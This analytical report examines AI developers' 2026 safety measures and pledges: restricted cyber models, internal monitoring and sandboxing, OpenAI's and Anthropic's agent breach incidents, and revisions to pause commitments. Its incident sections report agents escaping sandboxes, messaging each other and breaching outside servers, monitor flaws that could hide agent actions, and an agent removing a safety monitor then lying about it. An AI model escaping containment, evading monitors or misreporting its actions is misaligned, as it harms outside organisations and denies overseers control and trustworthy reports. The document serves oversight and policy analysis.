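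The images prove that Grok lacked an effective limit before 9 January, but not whether xAI had tried one that failed. The first restriction was "partial" at best. xAI announced a much stronger one within five days, so a shortage of time or engineers probably doesn't explain why Grok launched without it. More likely, the restriction would have made the product less appealing, because xAI offered permissive image-making as a feature, the "Spicy Mode" described in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026).

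Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A general-purpose image tool falls under the ban if it lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes. In *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), William Fry expects that a provider relying only on its terms of use would struggle to meet this standard. The ban came too late to apply to Grok's behaviour in January, but it would make a similar case much easier to judge.

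### The restricted release of Mythos and Astra

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back cyber abilities that customers would have paid for. Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview entirely from the public. Outsiders can't calculate the lost revenue because the model has no ordinary sales record. If Mythos was expensive to run, Anthropic gave up less than it appears, but it still let competitors keep selling to customers who might have switched to its best model.

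OpenAI restricted abilities of GPT-6 Astra rather than the whole model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the model had reached the "Critical" cyber level of the company's safety framework. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections.

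The general version, which went on sale two days later, refuses advanced cyber work. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers provide a further check on requests the model doesn't refuse, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the advanced abilities and planned to extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

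OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that whenever people outside the company use Astra with tools, OpenAI monitors the model for unauthorised actions. The overview describes a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. OpenAI uses a similar system for its own staff's work.

OpenAI still served the security market under the restriction. In November it offered a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of customers who test systems by attacking them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. The expense to OpenAI is lower than that figure, since it pays only for the computing power behind each credit and may gain a lasting customer. The restriction therefore caused a commercial loss, but probably a much smaller one than withholding Astra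 altogether would have.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers object to the limits on Daybreak Blue because they put defenders at a disadvantage to attackers, who can use open-weight models without safeguards. The objection is strongest for small organisations that can't easily get approval. Large public bodies have had more success getting approved. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among those with access, and reports that the EU's cyber agency used the models to find four flaws that have since been fixed. A wider release would help more defenders, but it would give attackers a model considerably stronger than the open ones they have now. OpenAI can reduce the disadvantage without a wider release by approving defenders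 faster.

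## Monitoring and isolating models inside the company

Product classifiers and restricted releases protect people once a model is on sale. By then, the company has usually been using it internally for some time. During training, the model attempts huge numbers of tasks, often with software tools, and staff may already be using early versions to write code. In 2026, several models broke into other organisations' computers while developers were still testing the models.

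A model can be more dangerous inside the company than after release. It may not have finished its safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) points out, and testers often switch off its safeguards. Newer models are also more persistent. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their test environment, but OpenAI reported that a newer model often kept trying, and looked for ways to act outside it.

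### The standard measures

The first protection is a sandbox, a test environment where the model's code runs on a virtual computer separated from the company's other systems. Developers also limit internet access. Many tasks need something from outside, such as a software package, so developers often let sandboxes reach a few approved services, each of which is a possible way out of the sandbox.

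Logs of every agent's actions prevent nothing unless someone reads them in time. Agents produce too much text for people to read, so software must do most of the reviewing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company built that summer. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its written reasoning where available, and the whole sequence of events. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

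None of these ideas was new in 2026. RAND had recommended limits on outgoing data and independent layers of defence two years earlier, though mainly to stop people stealing weights. METR examined agents inside four large developers in February and March. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, online by May, has sections on loss of control and on detecting and responding to critical safety incidents. OpenAI was already reviewing its agents' reasoning in much of its own work, which is the best evidence that the measure was ready.

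### OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which asks an agent to find and exploit a weakness in a program. Agents that were supposed to work separately, without internet access, got online, exchanged messages and looked for answers on the open-model platform Hugging Face. Between 10 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. No person had directed them to do so. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

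Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, after a security alert the day before, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's system for reviewing agents' reasoning covered many frontier training runs and most internal coding work, but OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the system did not run on these tests, so its use counts as "partial". Switching off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work is normal when testing a model's full ability, but that doesn't justify leaving out a monitor that only observes.

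OpenAI had also left out the instructions that tell its commercial models to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, restoring them along with the product's usual software reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. This omission is easier to defend than the missing monitor, because such instructions could also lower the scores that testers are trying to measure.

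Isolation was also "partial". The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and many workloads used the same login for it. OpenAI says the flaws in that service were previously unknown. Even when a flaw is unknown, a developer can assume that one exists and put another barrier behind it, as OpenAI now recommends to others.

OpenAI's handling of early warnings is harder to excuse. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. The shared service broke down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, before the leaders handling the problem understood why the agents' messages mattered.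 Agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Pausing one evaluation would have cost little, so expense probably does not explain the advice of 27 June. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who may stop a run, which suggests the staff on call did not have good ones.

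The account of May and June comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's admissions are credible, but a review that covered no events before 7 July could not establish whether the company had missed other warnings.

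Another problem was that some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym's creators had said so, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI is now expanding the training that rewards models for identifying a broken task and stopping safely. Removing or marking the doubtful tasks beforehand would have been a small job by comparison, though testers want some very hard tasks in a test of maximum ability.

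### What OpenAI changed and what it cost

| Protection | Before the incident | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Review of agents' reasoning and actions | Many frontier training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests | By 18 August, required for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above |
| Isolation | Separate sandboxes that could reach a shared service | Stronger virtual machines required from 20 July; the affected service removed |
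| Internet access | No direct access for these tests; some other research had access | Sharply reduced from 20 July; live access later removed from all frontier training |
| Logins | Many workloads shared one | Shared login removed from new workloads on 5 and 6 July |
| Stopping a run | Staff on call judged it unnecessary on 27 June | By 18 August, staff expected to pause after a severe alert unless they can rule it out |

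OpenAI wrote on 18 August that the stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that the safeguards required "meaningful compute". It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the share varies a lot between workloads.

That overhead is large, but it applies to only a limited part of the budget. The hypothetical developer used earlier to price classifiers has $5 billion a year for computing. If it spends $1 billion of that running models in monitored training and tests, the monitoring costs $200 million, or 4% of its computing budget. That is ten times what the later version of Anthropic's classifiers would cost the same developer. OpenAI's monitoring already works in stages, as those classifiers do, so it may not get cheaper in the same way.

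Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. The August statement gives no dollar figure for these measures, and a company has some interest in making its sacrifices sound large. Even so, losing two weeks of that training is a real setback for a developer racing its competitors.

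### The September pause and its end

OpenAI had to stop again within a month. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and it reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused frontier training. Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

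This time, the monitoring that OpenAI had added over the summer flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the July activity through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The September result is better evidence that the monitoring works, because OpenAI already knew about the July activity when it improved its monitors.

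Isolation had failed for a second time, however. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the September model had escaped from an "offline world" the company had already built, a stored copy of parts of the web in which agents can practise browsing. Much of the press coverage in October nonetheless presented offline training as a new decision. OpenAI had kept some outside connections for logging, metrics and authentication. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents attack the defences, and they found weaknesses "in almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

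OpenAI fixed what the agents had found and reserved computing power to run such attacks continuously. The results of these attacks now form part of its safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

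Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. That makes its earlier practice harder to defend, since at least one of its training experiments in May had internet access, though OpenAI can fairly answer that it first had to build a substitute. It will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't specified which improvements would be enough.

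The monitors also had weaknesses. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine its monitoring system as it stood when they arrived. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The public got only a broad summary of their 61-page report. In a separate case that came to light in October, a GPT-6 Astra agent doing internal coding work removed a safety monitor and then lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, which cites The Verge.

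By 18 November OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). If so, it closed the gap in coverage about four months after the incident. OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so Hugging Face, the most serious known case, was one of many.

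### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The tests dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

The test lacked an ordinary protection, a correctly closed environment, so isolation was "partial". Checking the boundary before a test starts takes less effort than most precautions in this field, but it is easy to get wrong. OpenAI missed a configuration error in September, when it was paying more attention to containment than ever before.

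The public did not hear about tests from as early as April until the end of July, nine days after OpenAI's own disclosure. It is unclear from the dates alone whether Anthropic overlooked the breaches until it searched its records, which would point to weak monitoring, or knew about them and waited. METR had reported new vulnerabilities in part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March, so the company had some warning that it was imperfect.

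In response, Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. According to a TechCrunch report that The Vanguard USA summarises, Anthropic began to limit its newest models' access to the live internet in October, about two weeks before OpenAI announced a similar policy that month. Both companies acted after similar accidents.

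The cases at Google and Meta involved tests outsourced to a contractor, Irregular, which makes it harder to say whose protection failed. That depends on who built the environment, who could see the logs and who had the authority to stop the run. Without those facts, a label for either company would be a guess. A developer is still responsible for choosing a contractor and setting its security requirements, but that doesn't show which measure was missing.

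### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

In February 2026, months before these incidents, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as "High" for cyber risk under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating triggered safeguards against misalignment, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the alleged omission could have been illegal.

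Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI interprets its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card.

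Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The critics are right about the procedure. OpenAI wrote the framework and could easily have amended it in public before releasing the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. When a developer can't measure an ability well, it should hesitate to leave out a safeguard on the grounds that the model lacks that ability. The July incident doesn't prove the Midas Project right, though, because other models caused it.

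OpenAI told Fortune that the safeguards weren't required and did not claim to have applied them, so the dispute is mostly about whether it had to. California's attorney general's office said that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Unless the state publishes a finding, OpenAI's violation of the law remains an allegation. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

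On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, although it had lobbied against the law a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, who warned that such rules could create a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals. OpenAI made much the same argument against state rules in 2025, when it wrote that early-stage teams often can't absorb the costs of compliance.

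Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and his objection depends on who would have to comply. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to large companies, so start-ups would not face the new costs unless California extended those duties to them. OpenAI had already begun paying for this kind of monitoring when it made the request, so the rule would mainly add costs for competitors of its size that had not.

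## Pause pledges and promised safety resources

Monitoring costs a developer money from the day it starts, but a promise to stop training if a model becomes too dangerous costs nothing to make and may please regulators and recruits. Keeping that promise when a model nears that point can be enormously expensive, because competitors go on releasing better models while the company waits.

Judging a pause pledge requires its exact wording, including any exceptions in footnotes, and the date of each version. It also requires knowing what triggers the pledge, who decides whether a model has reached that trigger, and whether the company built the safeguards, paused, or rewrote the pledge as the trigger approached. Rewriting a pledge isn't always wrong, but a company that does so weeks before it would have to act on the pledge owes a better explanation than one that does so years ahead.

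### Anthropic's pledge from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

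Under its pledge, Anthropic would test for the next level of danger every three months and each time a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It designed the tests to give early warning. If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were, unless closer analysis showed that the test had been too cautious. If a model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock down the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them.

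Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It assessed a model's danger without counting what rivals' language models could already do, so it couldn't use a rival's dangerous model to excuse its own. It made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

Williams and Freund explain in a footnote to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version, of October 2024, widened that exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Yet in March 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

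In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, seven weeks before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it did so because dangerous abilities don't fall naturally into levels. The same update kept part of the promise's substance by adding thresholds for more dangerous abilities, but the promise itself is best classed as withdrawn.

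Anthropic did not have to pause in May 2025, because it had prepared the classifiers and security controls. However, it had just narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic later wrote that it had managed ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", and that the policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards. If so, the pledge worked while it was only moderately difficult to keep.

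Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. It obliges the company to delay development and release in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
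- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

"Highly capable" was a high threshold, roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Neither situation covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, when a pause would have the greatest downside. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, and by July the text read "would strongly consider pausing", which leaves the decision with the company.

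Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, the danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited RAND's judgment of SL5 to support this. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

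Williams and Freund also mention the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

The unconditional pledge is therefore "withdrawn", and the evidence is very strong because both texts are public. "Unused" would be wrong because Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals continued, "has not yet arisen".

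Many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but they came to think that admitting the limits was better than retaining a promise the company wouldn't honour. That is a fair defence of the revision, but a weaker defence of Anthropic's conduct in the years before, when many people took the pledge to be binding and the company, as Williams and Freund note, failed to correct them.

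### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI published its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), three months after Anthropic's policy. In the second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, which matters because specifying a safeguard is easier than building one.

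OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause as soon as it appeared.

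| Policy | What triggers a pause | What ends it | Effect of careless rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A model nears a danger level before the safeguards are ready | Safeguards in place, or proof of a false alarm | None, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A "highly capable" model, and either a clear lead or rivals with strong safeguards | A strong safety argument, loss of the lead, or safeguards as good as the rivals' | They can remove the duty to pause |
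| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches Critical | OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements, on four conditions |

OpenAI's wording is the firmer of the two current approaches on paper, because its duty applies by default and a rival's behaviour can only weaken it. That duty was also the first to apply, when GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for cyber attacks in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer. Whether it kept its April 2025 promise depends on when it specified the Critical safeguards, when it first had good reason to think Astra needed them, and whether it had changed the clause by then.

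The charge against Google DeepMind and Meta is less specific. In July 2026 a panel of seven reviewers convened by the Future of Life Institute found that both companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds. The panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. The article doesn't quote the old and new wording for Google DeepMind or Meta, or distinguish weakened pledges from deleted ones. Calling either company's pledge "withdrawn" would first require comparing the two versions.

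All four companies also signed the Seoul commitments, in which they promised to stop if a model's risks stay above the company's thresholds. That promise has no exception for careless rivals, so it is hard to reconcile with a pause that depends on having a lead, though a company can reply that it sets the thresholds itself.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In the announcement, quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the team's work over four years.

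In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into broader research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). Days later, half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received the promised computing power, only far less through a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Quartz adds that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly kept turning down the team's requests for chips.

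OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. Later in 2024 it said it was still keeping the commitment, which it described as covering safety work across the whole company.

The wording left room for this dispute. One of Fortune's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. It also allowed OpenAI to leave most of the computing power to the last year, which ends in July 2027. The amount was fixed in 2023, so if OpenAI's total computing power doubled every year, the promised share would be only 2.5% of the total three years later. The promise was much smaller than "20%" suggests, which makes the reported failure to fund the team harder to excuse.

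OpenAI announced the team and the computing power together, so the computing power was probably meant for the team's work. If so, the label is "partial", though the evidence comes mainly from unnamed people. OpenAI interprets the promise more broadly, which would make the case "undisclosed" unless the company publishes how much computing power its safety work has used. A better promise would have specified a yearly amount, defined safety work and named someone to report on it.

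### Safety frameworks promised at Seoul

Publishing a safety framework is a much smaller step than pausing. The Seoul signatories promised to do it by the February 2025 summit, which gave them about nine months.

xAI had only a draft by then, which it said it would replace within three months. It published the finished framework in August. xAI can argue that the draft met the Seoul deadline, but it missed the date it had set itself, so the finished framework was "late".

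Some signatories seem to have published no framework. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks in March 2026, including Anthropic. At least four of the 16 original signatories therefore had no framework that the two counted a year after the deadline, even if all 12 companies were signatories. Williams and Freund don't name the missing companies, and a signatory may have published something they did not consider similar enough. Z.ai may be one such case.

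### Would a lone pause only help worse rivals?

Anthropic's main defence is that a company that stops alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. Every leading developer can make the same argument. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. The argument depends on several premises, and outsiders can check some of them.

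It assumes that competitors would carry on. Release dates and announcements can show afterwards whether they did. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a poor test because they lasted only weeks and Anthropic was holding back some of its own work around the same time.

The case for continuing also depends on competitors being less careful. Outsiders can check this roughly by comparing published safeguards, tests and system cards. Only one company can be the most careful, but if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each believe they are, each has a reason to continue and none of them stops. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

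*A company that pauses loses its lead only if the pause lasts longer than the lead.* A company that is eight months ahead and needs three months to finish its safeguards will still be five months ahead afterwards, even if its rivals never slow down. Anthropic accepts this logic in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it concedes that it will often not know whether its lead is long enough, because rivals keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead, and it benefits from finding that the lead is small.

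The hardest premise to check is that the company does enough good at the frontier to outweigh the danger of its own model. Anthropic argues that responsible developers who fall behind would lose their ability to do safety research. The 2023 policy is some evidence against the strongest version of this claim, because Anthropic planned to keep its existing models available to partners during a pause. It would have kept some revenue and could have kept studying those models. Customers would presumably leave as rivals improved, so the claim is more plausible for a two-year pause than for a two-month one.

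A pause by one company might also change what others do, though nobody can know this in advance. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible warning that could have prompted collective action. Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous tests suggests the opposite, since a company that can't demonstrate a danger will struggle to convince governments of it.

Version 3.0 makes the defence easier to examine. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by what rivals are doing, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in its Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

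Even a sound version of the argument excuses only the refusal to pause. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of ability. Careless rivals are a poor reason to withhold those promises, because keeping them would reduce the company's lead only slightly.

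## Comparing measures by cost and visibility

Anthropic kept its classifiers, which use computing power, but dropped a pledge that could have made it lose its place at the frontier. Cases like this suggest that developers adopt safety measures that are visible and place little burden on them, and neglect those that are burdensome and hidden. If so, regulators can mostly leave system cards to the companies and should concentrate on measures such as weight security.

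A fair test of the claim needs definitions that two people could apply to the same case and get the same answer. Without them, "costly" could mean anything a developer skipped, which would make the claim easy to defend.

### Two scales

Developers pay for safety measures in several ways, and these don't convert neatly into dollars. A measure counts as costly here if it meets at least one of four conditions, and as cheap if it meets none:

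- Money and computing power: it uses more than 1% of the developer's yearly computing budget, or the same amount in cash.
- Launch time: it holds up a release or a major training run by more than a week.
- Staff productivity: it changes the daily work of most researchers.
- Product quality and users: it removes something the developer sells or advertises, or gives many users a reason to leave.

A measure's cost here is what it would have added to the developer's spending at the time. Monitoring all agents in training and tests would be costly, taking about 4% of the computing budget of the hypothetical developer used earlier. Extending an existing monitor to one set of cyber tests would be cheap. Costs also change, so a classifier that was costly in early 2025 could be cheap a year later.

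A measure is visible if someone with ordinary access to the product and the internet could find out whether it was in place, even if the developer refused to comment. For example, anyone can look for a system card or see whether a model is on sale. A measure is hidden if outsiders need a company document, a leak or special permission to learn about it. A company announcement doesn't make a hidden measure visible, because readers still have to trust the company.

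The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and some costs are estimates, especially the number of days a test would have taken. The scales still make the claim testable. If it is right, developers will have applied low-cost, visible measures most often and high-cost, hidden ones least often. The claim makes no clear prediction about how the two mixed groups compare.

### The White House commitments, scored from public documents

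The most systematic evidence comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the commitments' wording. A company got a point only if its own public documents, rather than leaks or press reports, showed as of 31 December 2024 that it had done what the indicator described.

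Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people who each awarded points at random about half the time would agree on about half of the cases. The scorers therefore achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance, though the paper calls their agreement substantial. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments, such as the promise to protect children.

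The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92.2% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
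| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 22.9% |

The highest-scoring measure is visible and the lowest-scoring one is hidden, which appears to support the claim. The top score is inflated, though, because companies that made no audio or image models got full credit for marking such content. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was 83.9%, still the highest in the study.

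The paper gives the average score for weight security as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, without explaining the difference. The gap appears to come from inconsistent scoring of the data company Palantir. The detailed tables give Palantir all three points by default because it isn't a frontier developer, but the introduction lists it among the companies that scored zero. The companies earned 11 of 48 possible points (22.9%) if Palantir's three are counted, and 8 (17%) if they aren't.

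The low score for weight security could reflect poor disclosure, neglect or both. A company gets a point for a hidden measure only if it applies the measure and publishes evidence of it. The average would be about 17% if all 16 companies guarded their weights well but only one in six described how, or if only one in six guarded them well and all of those said so. Any study of public documents will therefore tend to give hidden measures low scores, whatever the companies do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing proof. They add that, for each of the three security indicators, at least one company published evidence of meeting it, so others could probably disclose more without much risk.

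The score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is better evidence, and it counts against the claim. These rewards are cheap, and they work only if outsiders know about them, yet eight of the 16 companies scored zero.

The indicators on public reporting also don't fit the claim well. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations, even though both kinds of report are equally visible and writing up finished tests costs little. Some of the other 11 companies may not have run the tests, and running them would have cost more than reporting them. Describing a model's abilities also helps to sell it, an advantage that neither the cost scale nor the visibility scale measures.

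### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and relies more on expert judgment. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute collected public documents and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

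Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got C, Meta got D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The report's text gives OpenAI a C+, but the company's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required for that grade.

These overall grades can't be used to test the claim because each one mixes visible and hidden measures, so the evidence on single indicators is more useful. The table shows the number of companies for which the institute found evidence of each measure. The rows on tests, trials and reviews concern each company's leading model at the time.

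| Measure | Type | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Cheap, visible | 5 |
| Rewards programme for reporting flaws | Cheap, visible | 5 |
| Tests for biological or chemical dangers | Cheap in basic form, hidden | 5 |
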